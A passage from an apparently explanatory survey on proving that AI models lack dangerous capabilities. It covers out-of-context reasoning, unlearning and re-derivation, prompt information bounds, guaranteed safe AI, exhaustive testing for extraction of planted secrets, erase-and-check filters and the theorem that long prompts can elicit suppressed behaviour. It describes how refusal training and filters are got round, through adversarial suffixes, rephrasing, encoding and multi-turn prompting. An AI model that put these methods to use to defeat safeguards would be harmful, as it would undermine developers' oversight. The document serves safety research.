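In the best-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". Distances from three known cities are normally enough to locate an unknown one. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, added noise, and gave the model about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden places. They then asked what City 50337 was and what people ate there, without including any distances in the prompt or allowing chain of thought. The model did consistently better than a baseline that allowed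 for lucky guesses, and could say that the city was Paris. In other tasks, models trained on single coin flips could state the coin's bias, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers compared them on, which suggests that larger models are better at this. Performance was still unreliable, and the model failed to learn some functions at all.

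Later work found that models learn other things that no document states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to pick risky options could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave in general as if it lived in the nineteenth century. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can also use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

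In all the experiments with a hidden quantity or habit, the researchers concentrated the evidence. Thousands of statements about where one unknown city lies are much easier to learn from than stray remarks in a web-sized collection of text. The best evidence about ordinary training comes from *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents with terms related to biological threats. The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions that didn't let them compare the answer options, so models of that size did not put together whatever traces were left. However, the filter was deliberately broad, and the stricter version dropped over 8% of the pre-training documents, which will have removed many of the traces too. A narrower filter or a larger model could give a different result.

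### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the same filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which they had another model write from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial for them with it. Models saw only the question in the "closed-book" version and also saw the abstract in the "open-book" version. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book version, where they could read the answer.

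Further training could partly prevent this. *Circuit breaking* scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen topic, and models trained this way often failed even when they were given the answer. Filtering gave good protection against fine-tuning alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the relevant text.

The open-book result is solid, but it is about reading comprehension. It shows that a filtered model can still use a passage that contains the answer, which few people would have doubted. It doesn't show that the model could take a short description and work out what it leaves unsaid, which is the more worrying possibility. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the harmful text, a person can use the tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. They also suggest that a company hosting its own model could give trusted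 users a database on a sensitive subject and withhold it from everyone else.

### Forgotten algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, come closest to testing whether a model can work something out again by itself. They used 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained a separate copy of each model to stop revealing that algorithm. During training, another model rewarded answers that were readable and disclosed nothing about the algorithm.

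The researchers then gave the unlearned model a programming problem, with a time limit, that called for the missing algorithm or a variant of it. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt it got written feedback, by default from another copy of itself. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in plain language.

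| Model | Average recovery, no hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model ever succeeded without hints. One of these was Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which surprised mathematicians in 1969 by using fewer multiplications than they had thought necessary. With step-by-step hints, Gemma produced it in 88% of trials. The models often recovered simpler algorithms without hints, and Gemma solved the shortest-path problem this way 88% of the time.

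Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate without hints as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent, because some memory of the algorithms probably remained. After unlearning, the models still revealed knowledge of the algorithms in 4% to 10% of test questions on average. For Dijkstra's algorithm the share was 18% to 28%, so some of the models' successes with it may have been recall.

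But the rates may also be too low. In some models, the unlearning damaged more than knowledge of the targeted algorithm. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46% in the copy that had forgotten how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in file decompression. That copy may have failed to recover the algorithm because it had become worse at reasoning. In another experiment, which included two larger models, the researchers left the weights unchanged and only blocked the tokens that spell an algorithm's name. The average success rate still dropped by 23 percentage points. Those models kept all their original knowledge, so a failure to recover an algorithm is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

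Zero successes in 128 trials also does not show that the true success rate is zero. If the trials were independent, the rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. At a rate of 2%, a user who can test code automatically would have a 95% chance of at least one success in about 150 attempts.

The larger problem is that the models tested were small. The most capable models now prove conjectures that had been open for decades. A new proof is a cleaner test of whether a model can work something out than an unlearned algorithm is, because the training data contained no proof to remember and no unlearning had damaged the model. Models that can do this seem unlikely to fail on the same nine algorithms, most of which an undergraduate can follow. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings carry over to larger models. Their experiment shows that small models damaged by unlearning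 fail to reinvent many things, but it gives the developer of a frontier model very little evidence that a removed capability will stay removed.

### Counting bits

One could object to much of this that knowledge the user supplies isn't the model's. If someone pastes a recipe into the prompt and the model repeats it, the ability to write it was the user's. Shumailov and colleagues ask who is responsible when a small, harmless piece of information leads to a dangerous conclusion, but they leave the question open.

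For some kinds of knowledge, arithmetic can separate the two contributions. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat a prompt as a channel that carries a limited amount of information. Suppose the user has one of *K* equally likely tasks in mind, and any single way of responding to two different tasks has an average loss of at least *δ*. If at most *B* bits about the task get through to the part of the system that solves it, the average loss over these tasks is at least

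$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{B+1}{\log_2 K}\right).$$

When log₂ *K* is larger than *B* + 1, this is above zero however well the developer trained the system, because there are too many possible tasks to identify the right one from the prompt.

A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most

$$1{,}000 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15{,}600 \text{ bits},$$

or slightly under two kilobytes. (Ordinary English carries much less, because most sequences of 1,000 tokens are gibberish.) Now imagine a table of 100,000 yes-or-no facts, each as unpredictable as a coin flip and unrelated to the others. A user who knows the whole table writes one 1,000-token prompt to help a model answer questions about any entry. The model has no tools and no trace of the table in its weights. If it gets a share *e* of the entries wrong, Shannon's theory of lossy compression requires that

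$$100{,}000 \times \big(1 - h(e)\big) \le 15{,}600, \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

The smallest error rate that satisfies this is about 27%, so even an ideal model with an ideal prompt would get at most about 73% of the entries right, compared with 50% by guessing.

The same inequality can show that a model's weights already contained some of the information. Answering 90% of the entries correctly takes about 53,000 bits of information about the table. If the model does this with a 1,000-token prompt and no tools, at least 37,000 of those bits must have been in its weights.

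For facts of this kind, the reply is right. A prompt can supply only a limited amount of information, and a body of independent facts that exceeds that limit has to come from the weights or from tools. The limit rises with the length of the prompt. At 100,000 tokens it is about 1.6 million bits, many times what the whole table needs. The claim about Heron, the hypothetical model with its Perl removed, allows 200 words from a list of 5,000, or fewer than 2,500 bits.

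### Where the count fails

Most dangerous skills have structure, as multiplication does, unlike a table of coin flips. The products of all pairs of three-digit numbers make a table of 810,000 entries, or about 16 million bits if each is stored as a six-digit number. A model that had forgotten every entry could still rebuild the table from a description of long multiplication, which fits in a paragraph.

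Let *X* be the removed knowledge and *W* everything the model retains. The number of bits a prompt has to supply is roughly the conditional entropy

$$H(X \mid W),$$

the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *W* and has unlimited time to think. For the random table this is 100,000 bits. For a theorem that follows from axioms the model has kept, it is zero, even if the proof fills a book. The bit count then sets no limit at all, because the prompt only has to say which theorem the user wants. "A tiger is a big striped cat" takes about seven tokens, or roughly 110 bits, and it brings back every conclusion about tigers that the model can draw from what it knows about cats.

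Scattered traces of a fact also lower the entropy. If a filter removes every sentence that identifies City 50337 as Paris but leaves its distances to other cities in the training data, almost no uncertainty remains about which city it is.

A claim of absence covers every permitted prompt, so deciding who deserves credit for an answer doesn't settle it. A developer can exclude prompts that contain the answer, such as a pasted Perl program. Excluding every short, harmless-looking definition from which a capable model could derive the answer is much harder, because the developer would have to know what follows from each definition.

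Re-derivation can be ruled out completely for one kind of knowledge. If someone draws a 128-bit key at random after training has ended, the weights can't contain any information about it. A model whose prompt and tools are also independent of the key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of printing it on any one attempt, and proving this doesn't require inspecting the weights. Algorithms and theorems are at the opposite extreme, because a good enough reasoner can always find them again in principle. Designing a toxin lies somewhere in between, because it draws both on general chemistry, from which a lot can be inferred, and on laboratory measurements. Nobody knows how to calculate *H*(*X* | *W*) for a real model and a real science. Even a value of zero wouldn't show how long the reasoning would take, and a model that needs a billion tokens to rediscover a method can't do so within a limit of a thousand.

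## The case for proofs over a stated set of prompts

A bank that offers customers an AI assistant may want to know whether the assistant could print another customer's password. The bank needs a proof that covers only one model, the requests its app accepts, and a definition of printing a password. The proof doesn't have to use a method that works for every model, or hold if someone retrains the weights. Defenders of formal proof think developers can narrow many questions about dangerous capabilities this way, and that some of the narrower questions have provable answers.

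### World model, specification and verifier

The most ambitious programme of this kind is "guaranteed safe" AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues define by three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

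"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and tools that generate attacks automatically reach levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a finite run also quantifies how much of the input space remains unexamined. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can take the form of a formal proof that the probability is zero. At level 10, a person can read and check the proof.

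Part of the case for these proofs is that testing has a poor record against determined users. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

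Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) predicted in *Provably safe systems* that AI would take over the hard work of writing proofs, which a small, trusted program could then check. That forecast has held up well. But they also expect that deployed software will generally not be neural networks, because the internals of language models look too messy to verify. They would have AI discover an algorithm, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove things about the code. This plan would replace general-purpose models where safety matters most, so it offers little to a developer who wants a certificate for a language model.

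Critics object mainly to the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs are about symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people is much harder. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

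Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has to convince everyone that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has far more weights than verification tools can handle, and that a proof that treats its rounded, finite-precision numbers as exact real numbers applies to a different model.

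*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the programme's side, argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If it does, everything that follows from the claim is true, even though nobody could predict the exact temperature. The reply adds that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that people building a world model at least have to write them down.

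How long such a guarantee lasts depends on how often the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if it errs with probability at most *ε* per step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. At an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. They therefore suggest certifying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

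A claim about which text a model prints needs no world model, because it only relates inputs to outputs. Dickson's objection then applies to the judge. A judge can check whether an output contains a given password just by comparing strings. But whether an output describes a working toxin depends on chemistry and human biology, so a proof about toxins needs a model of both, or a stand-in such as a list of forbidden sequences. The programme's more modest examples use stand-ins. One is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain named pathogens, which is a much weaker guarantee than proving it cannot make anything harmful.

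### Every prompt in a grammar

If the permitted prompts are few enough, a developer can run them all, as Feng and Stiller did in their experiment with planted secrets. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on made-up 16-character secrets, each belonging to a named project, and then trained the models to refuse to reveal the secrets. Eight secrets and three levels of refusal training per model gave 48 combinations of secret and model state.

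The permitted prompts came from a small grammar with four parts: a role for the speaker, a request, a format for the answer, and a circumstance that put pressure on the model. With eight options for each part, there were 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret. The model always picked the top-scoring token and wrote at most 256 tokens. Thirty of the 48 combinations leaked, and the other 18 did not leak on any prompt.

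For those 18, the record of all 4,096 outputs proves absence over the grammar. It involves no sampling error and no theory of how the model works. But the proof covers nothing outside the grammar. In a separate experiment, an automated search that could write its own prompts extracted one of those 18 secrets. (The search also ran the model in different batches, so Feng and Stiller can't attribute the difference to the wording alone.)

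This was also the secret whose verdict depended on batching. One of the 4,096 prompts made the model reveal it when the prompts ran in groups of eight, but none did when they ran one at a time. A likely reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of addition can slightly change the total, and even a tiny change can affect which token scores highest. Across the 48 combinations, the two ways of running the model gave different results for 342 prompts, although the total number of leaks was almost the same (2,489 and 2,485). On the original models, which had never seen the secrets, about a third of the outputs changed, but none contained a secret.

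Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about rounding therefore matters in practice, even for a claim this simple. Exhaustive testing has an advantage over a proof on paper because it uses the actual rounded arithmetic. Repeating the single-prompt run in the same order reproduced every output exactly. A certificate of this kind should therefore specify the software, hardware and batching along with the prompts.

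Testing every prompt works for short forms and menus. A grammar with ten parts and eight options for each produces about a billion prompts, which a system running a thousand prompts a second could finish in under two weeks. If the grammar had twenty parts, the same system would need more than 30 million years. The bank could make its assistant checkable by replacing free text with drop-down menus, but it would lose most of the reason for using a general-purpose model.

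### What a clean sample allows

When there are too many prompts to run, a developer can test a random sample. Suppose a share *μ* of the permitted prompts leak, and the developer tests *k* prompts, choosing each independently and at random. The probability that none of them leaks is

$$(1-\mu)^k.$$

If this is below 5%, a clean sample would have been surprising, so the developer can reject that value of *μ* at 95% confidence. The largest share that survives is

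$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \;\le\; \frac{\ln 20}{k} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{k}.$$

This is the source of the rule of 3/*n* for *n* clean trials. With 256 tests, *u* is about 1.16%, so up to 47 of the 4,096 prompts in the grammar could still leak. A developer who never tests the same prompt twice gets a slightly lower limit. If 47 prompts leaked, 256 different prompts would miss them all with probability 4.73%, just low enough to rule out 47 at the 5% level. If 46 leaked, the probability would be 5.05%, so 46 leaking prompts remain possible after a clean sample.

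Ruling out the last few leaking prompts takes nearly as much work as testing every prompt. To have a 95% chance of finding one leaking prompt among 4,096, a developer must test 3,892 of them. If seven prompts leak, 1,426 tests are enough, and if twenty leak, 569 are. Feng and Stiller found seven or fewer leaking prompts in 13 of the 30 combinations that leaked. An audit of 256 random prompts would be expected to miss 41% of the leaking combinations entirely, and those 13 account for most of the expected misses.

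If the draws are independent, so that the same prompt can come up again, sampling takes more tests than trying every prompt once. Getting *u* below one prompt in 4,096 takes about 12,300 clean draws, three times the number of prompts in the grammar. The same ratio holds for a domain of any size, so sampling is never a shortcut to proving that no prompt leaks, and can only put an upper bound on how common leaks are.

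Choosing prompts more intelligently has limited benefits. Feng and Stiller tried a method that favours prompts sharing parts with those that have already leaked. With 256 tests, it typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice. But it missed about 43% of the leaking combinations entirely, roughly the same as random choice, because it has nothing to work from until it finds a first leak. An adaptive search also breaks the assumption of independent draws, so testers who try to provoke a model for a week and fail can't put their number of attempts into the formula and report a bound.

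### Calculating the worst prompt

A proof can cover far more prompts than anyone could run if the network's design lets the certifier calculate which prompt comes closest to causing a leak. Feng and Stiller show how this works for a very simple transformer. Its one attention head takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, and the model then outputs either "leak" or "safe".

Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the token at position *i*. Depending on the token and its position, the head gives it a positive weight *b*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) and a value *v*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>). With a fixed bias *β*, the network leaks when

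$$\beta + \frac{\sum_i b_i(x_i)\,v_i(x_i)}{\sum_i b_i(x_i)} > 0.$$

The denominator is always positive, so multiplying through by it doesn't change the answer. The condition becomes

$$\sum_i b_i(x_i)\,\big(v_i(x_i)+\beta\big) > 0.$$

This is a sum with one term per position, and each term depends only on the token at its own position. The certifier can therefore pick the highest-scoring token at each position separately. In the following example, prompts have three tokens, each either 0 or 1, and *β* = −0.5.

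| Position | Token | Weight | Value | Weight × (value − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The most dangerous prompt is 1, 0, 0, and its scores add up to −0.1. Since this total is below zero, none of the eight prompts leaks. With a thousand positions, the certifier would need only 2,000 numbers to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

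The method still works if the network has some earlier layers, as long as they are *local*, meaning that each position draws only on itself and a few positions before it. With two local layers that each draw on three positions, the value at any position depends on five tokens. Neighbouring positions share most of those tokens, so the certifier can't choose the tokens for each position separately. Instead, it can work through the prompt from left to right and keep the best score so far for every possible combination of the last four tokens.

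The work grows linearly with the prompt's length but exponentially with the number of tokens that can affect one position. Feng and Stiller prove that the total is polynomial if the vocabulary is fixed and the number of tokens affecting a position grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. If five tokens can affect each position, a vocabulary of two tokens gives 32 combinations to consider per position, while a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 3 × 10²³. The method is therefore impractical for ordinary text, even though it counts as efficient in theory.

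The method fails once the model has a second *global* layer, in which positions can draw on the whole prompt. Feng and Stiller prove this with a problem about dividing the nodes of a network into two groups. Each bit of the prompt assigns one node to a group. The first global layer checks whether each link joins nodes in different groups. The second counts the links that do, and the model leaks if there are at least *K*. Changing one bit now affects every link at that node, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens at others. Deciding whether any division reaches *K* is a well-known NP-complete problem, so certifying that the model doesn't leak is co-NP-complete, even with one head per layer.

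Commercial language models have many global layers with many heads in each, and they do further processing after every layer. The efficient algorithm therefore doesn't apply to any of them. A trained model may still have some regularity that makes a proof easier, but finding it is difficult.

### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such regularities in small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy. The longest proof runs the model on every list, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each.

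A shorter proof relies on an explanation of how the model works. If the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can group many lists together and consider only the worst case in each group. No explanation fits a trained network perfectly, so the proof must allow for the largest error that the unexplained part could cause. These allowances accumulate across steps, so the final bound may be far below the true accuracy.

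"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but a more faithful explanation of the model made the bounds tighter. The paper identifies the buildup of small, unstructured errors as a major obstacle to proving such bounds for larger models.

This trade-off is worse for proofs of absence. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, a proof that it is right at least 90% of the time is still useful. But a proof that a model prints a password on at most 10% of prompts is nearly worthless, because an attacker needs only one that works. A compact proof of absence has to bring the bound down to zero. That may be possible if the model is nowhere near printing the password, since a loose bound is then enough, but not if the password is stored in the model's weights and the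 model has only been trained to refuse.

### Prompts close to a known one

Another way to limit the domain is to start from a known prompt and allow only small changes. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and an attacker may add up to two at the end, there are about 2.5 billion prompts to run. Allowing a third raises the number to 125 trillion, so running every prompt quickly becomes impractical.

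Some defences avoid running all the altered prompts. *Erase-and-check*, by Kumar and colleagues (2024), protects a filter that rejects harmful prompts. Attackers sometimes get a harmful prompt past the filter by adding strings of apparent nonsense. The defence applies the filter to the prompt and to every version of it with up to *d* tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

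The proof of its guarantee is short. Suppose the filter flags a prompt *P*, and an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to it. One of the erased versions is then *P* itself, so the defence rejects the altered prompt. The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end, there are 21 versions. If the attacker may add up to three tokens anywhere, and the altered prompt is 120 tokens long, there are 288,101.

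Feng and Stiller note that this guarantee covers only how inputs are classified, and that it depends on what the filter itself flags. If the filter flags a request for a password, it will still flag the request with 20 tokens of nonsense attached. If an attacker rephrases the request and the filter doesn't recognize it, the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover the model's response to a prompt that gets through, so a developer can't use it alone to prove that the model never prints a password. Each extra version of a prompt that the filter checks is also another chance for it to reject an honest user's harmless prompt by mistake.

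### Checking the answer

Like Melo and colleagues, Feng and Stiller describe a filter that replaces any answer the judge rejects with a harmless default. Its guarantee covers prompts of every length, and the developer can replace the model without redoing the proof. The developer must ensure that the filter works correctly and that no output can bypass it.

The guarantee for the whole system covers only leaks that the judge can detect. In Feng and Stiller's experiments, the judge removes spaces and punctuation and looks for the exact secret. It also decodes one layer of base64, a common way of writing data in letters and digits. A filter with this judge would let through a secret written backwards, or a secret split across two answers. The proof would still be correct, because neither case meets the judge's definition of a leak.

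A stricter judge will block more harmless answers. Feng and Stiller tested a detector that flags any run of 16 characters that could be a secret of the right form. By design, it catches every leak their main judge would catch, but 44% of the outputs it flagged did not contain the real secret. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. A bank may be happy to block any answer that looks like a password, but a chemistry tutor that blocked every answer resembling part of a toxin recipe would not be useful.

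Pérez-Acle uses the theory of computation to reach a similar position on a gatekeeper that reviews programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper can't classify every program correctly, but it may still be able to use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It can either allow or refuse the programs in between. The same reasoning makes output filters attractive to supporters of guaranteed safe AI, who would have a verifier check a system's outputs before they take effect. Checking one proposed action is much easier than proving something about every action the system might propose.

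Such a filter can protect a company's own service, but it can't support a claim that a model lacks a capability when anyone can download the model's weights and run them without the filter.

### Longer prompts

All these guarantees except the output filter's depend on a limit on the prompts. A limit on length may be especially important. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length.

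They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, *P*₋, and a well-behaved one, *P*₊:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The share *α* may be tiny. A prompt *s* changes the balance between the two sources, because it is evidence about which of them is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the badly behaved source become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

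Suppose an attacker writes a prompt in the style of *P*₋, and each sentence multiplies the second fraction by about *e*^*β*. After *n* sentences the odds have grown by a factor of about *e*^(*βn*). If *α* is one in a million and *β* is 1, the badly behaved source becomes the more likely one after 14 sentences, and after 20 the odds in its favour are nearly 500 to 1. If further training makes the behaviour a million times rarer, reducing *α* to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 28 sentences, only twice as many.

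The result depends on three assumptions. The share *α* must be above zero, so the result doesn't cover a behaviour that training has removed completely. The two sources must also stay distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence from *P*₋ adds at least a fixed amount of evidence on average, however long the text already is. If the sources became alike after ten sentences, the odds would stop growing. Finally, the attacker must be able to write a prompt as long as the argument requires. In experiments with LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, Wolf and colleagues found that longer prompts of this kind brought a model's output closer to that of a badly behaved version.

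The theorem is about behaviours such as rudeness or dishonesty, and it guarantees only that a prompt can make the model act like *P*₋. If *P*₋ can't design a toxin either, the theorem doesn't imply that any prompt can make the model design one. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for claims that rest on training a model to refuse, but a much smaller one for claims that the model never had the relevant knowledge.

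The theorem shows that some long enough prompt will elicit the capability but leaves open whether a short one would too, so a developer still has to prove absence for the permitted lengths by other means. The theorem also shows that such a proof can't be assumed to extend to longer prompts. A proof that covers prompts of up to 200 words may fail at 400, even though the model hasn't changed.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to conversations by adding an assumption about how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence. An attacker limited to short messages can spread the text over many turns, and the model's replies also count as evidence. A fixed protective instruction at the start of the conversation only increases the amount of text the attacker needs. The restricted claim about Heron, the hypothetical model with its Perl removed, limits a prompt to 200 words. That limit is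 effective only if the claim also requires every prompt to start a new conversation.

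## Whether a limit on reasoning length makes absence provable

The claim about Heron also limits its reasoning and answer to 1,000 tokens in total. A model runs once for each token it writes, so this limits how many computations it can do one after another. Several theorems show that some tasks need many sequential steps, whatever the model's weights are. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the number of layers, so a proof of this kind would still hold after fine-tuning.

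### Circuit depth

A *circuit* is a network of simple gates with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's *depth* is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps have to happen in sequence.

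Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a task at every length *n* requires a family of circuits, one for each length. The class *TC⁰* contains the tasks that can be solved by a family whose depth stays the same as *n* grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Gates may have any number of inputs, and the circuits may use *majority* gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count, and TC⁰ includes sorting, multiplication and division. The class *AC⁰* has the same definition, except that its circuits cannot use majority gates.

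A transformer produces each token in one *forward pass* through a fixed number of layers. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass stays inside TC⁰ if the number of bits in each of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. The idea is that each attention layer computes weighted averages, which a constant-depth circuit can also compute. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that extra width doesn't help, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than is practical. If the number of bits is fixed, a single pass stays inside AC⁰ and can't even count without limit.

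### Rearranging five cards

Five cards lie in a row, A B C D E. Move *p* takes the third card and puts it first. Move *q* takes the last card and puts it third. Doing *p* and then *q* gives C A E B D, but doing *q* and then *p* gives E A B C D. Because the order matters, counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to predict the result.

We can reach 60 of the 120 possible orders by repeating these two moves. The task is to find the final order of the cards after a list of *n* rearrangements, each drawn from those 60. One method is to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight rearrangements take three rounds and a thousand take ten, so the depth grows with the logarithm of *n*. The class *NC¹* consists of the tasks that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing these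 rearrangements is as hard as any task in NC¹. If a single pass could do it for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Complexity theorists generally assume that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use a slightly stronger form of that assumption to prove that, on long random lists, a single pass does barely better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. The proof disguises any list *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ as a random one by inserting random rearrangements *h*₀, …, *h*ₙ that cancel out:

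$$(h_0^{-1}g_1h_1)(h_1^{-1}g_2h_2)\cdots(h_{n-1}^{-1}g_nh_n) = h_0^{-1}\,(g_1g_2\cdots g_n)\,h_n.$$

Someone who knows *h*₀ and *h*ₙ can undo them and recover the original answer. So if a shallow circuit beat guessing on random lists, it could be run on many disguised copies of any given list, and the pattern of its answers would reveal the right one. Typical lists are therefore about as hard as the worst ones. The completeness results about certification are weaker in this respect, because they leave open how common the hard cases are.

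With a chain of thought, the task is easy. The model writes down the order of the cards after each rearrangement, so each step depends only on the last order written and the next rearrangement, which have just 3,600 possible combinations. He and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to do this, and the models answered correctly every time on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When they replaced the finished chain with filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models that wrote down only some of the intermediate orders also did no better than guessing.

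### Long lists and actual lengths

The claim that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is still an assumption, even after a year in which AI systems settled many famous problems. In November 2026 they proved VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof doesn't separate the corresponding classes of ordinary circuits or supply a technique for doing so. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reports theoretical computer science results produced by an unreleased model, but none of them separates TC⁰ from NC¹.

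What mathematicians can prove about TC⁰ without the assumption is very weak. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives the best known bounds, which say that a circuit of depth *d* needs about

$$n^{\,1+c^{-d}}$$

wires for certain tasks, where *c* is a constant. The best proven value of *c* is about 2.41. With a depth of ten and a million inputs, the formula exceeds one million by only 0.2%, and a circuit needs a million wires just to read its input.

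A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would not establish that any particular model lacks the ability either. It would show that every fixed depth fails on long enough lists, but not how long they must be. Combining a million rearrangements in pairs takes only 20 rounds, and a large model may have a hundred layers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that softmax transformers with rounded numbers can do a version of this without any chain of thought. They can check whether a list up to a chosen length puts the cards back in their starting order, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of that length. Some setting of a large model's weights may therefore handle every list that fits in its context window.

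Trained models fail much sooner than that. Without a chain, He and colleagues' two-layer models kept track of about 8 rearrangements, their four-layer models about 30, and their eight-layer models about 110. These figures measure only the models they trained, and the best possible weights may do better.

Results from larger models are even harder to interpret. He and colleagues posed the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, none scored above 3%, even on lists of four. They did equally badly on two easier versions of the task that do lie inside TC⁰, so a lack of depth can't be the whole explanation. These low scores are ordinary test failures and don't confirm the theorem; better prompting or training might raise them.

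Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims to provide what a developer would want, a numerical limit for a particular architecture. It describes a ceiling on reasoning depth that depends only on a model's layers and width, and reports values between 19 and 31 for twelve architectures. If this were a general limit on written steps, it would be hard to reconcile with the four-layer models that composed 128 rearrangements perfectly. The thesis also reports that systems with tools do better than models reasoning alone, so a deployer who relied on the ceiling would have to exclude tools.

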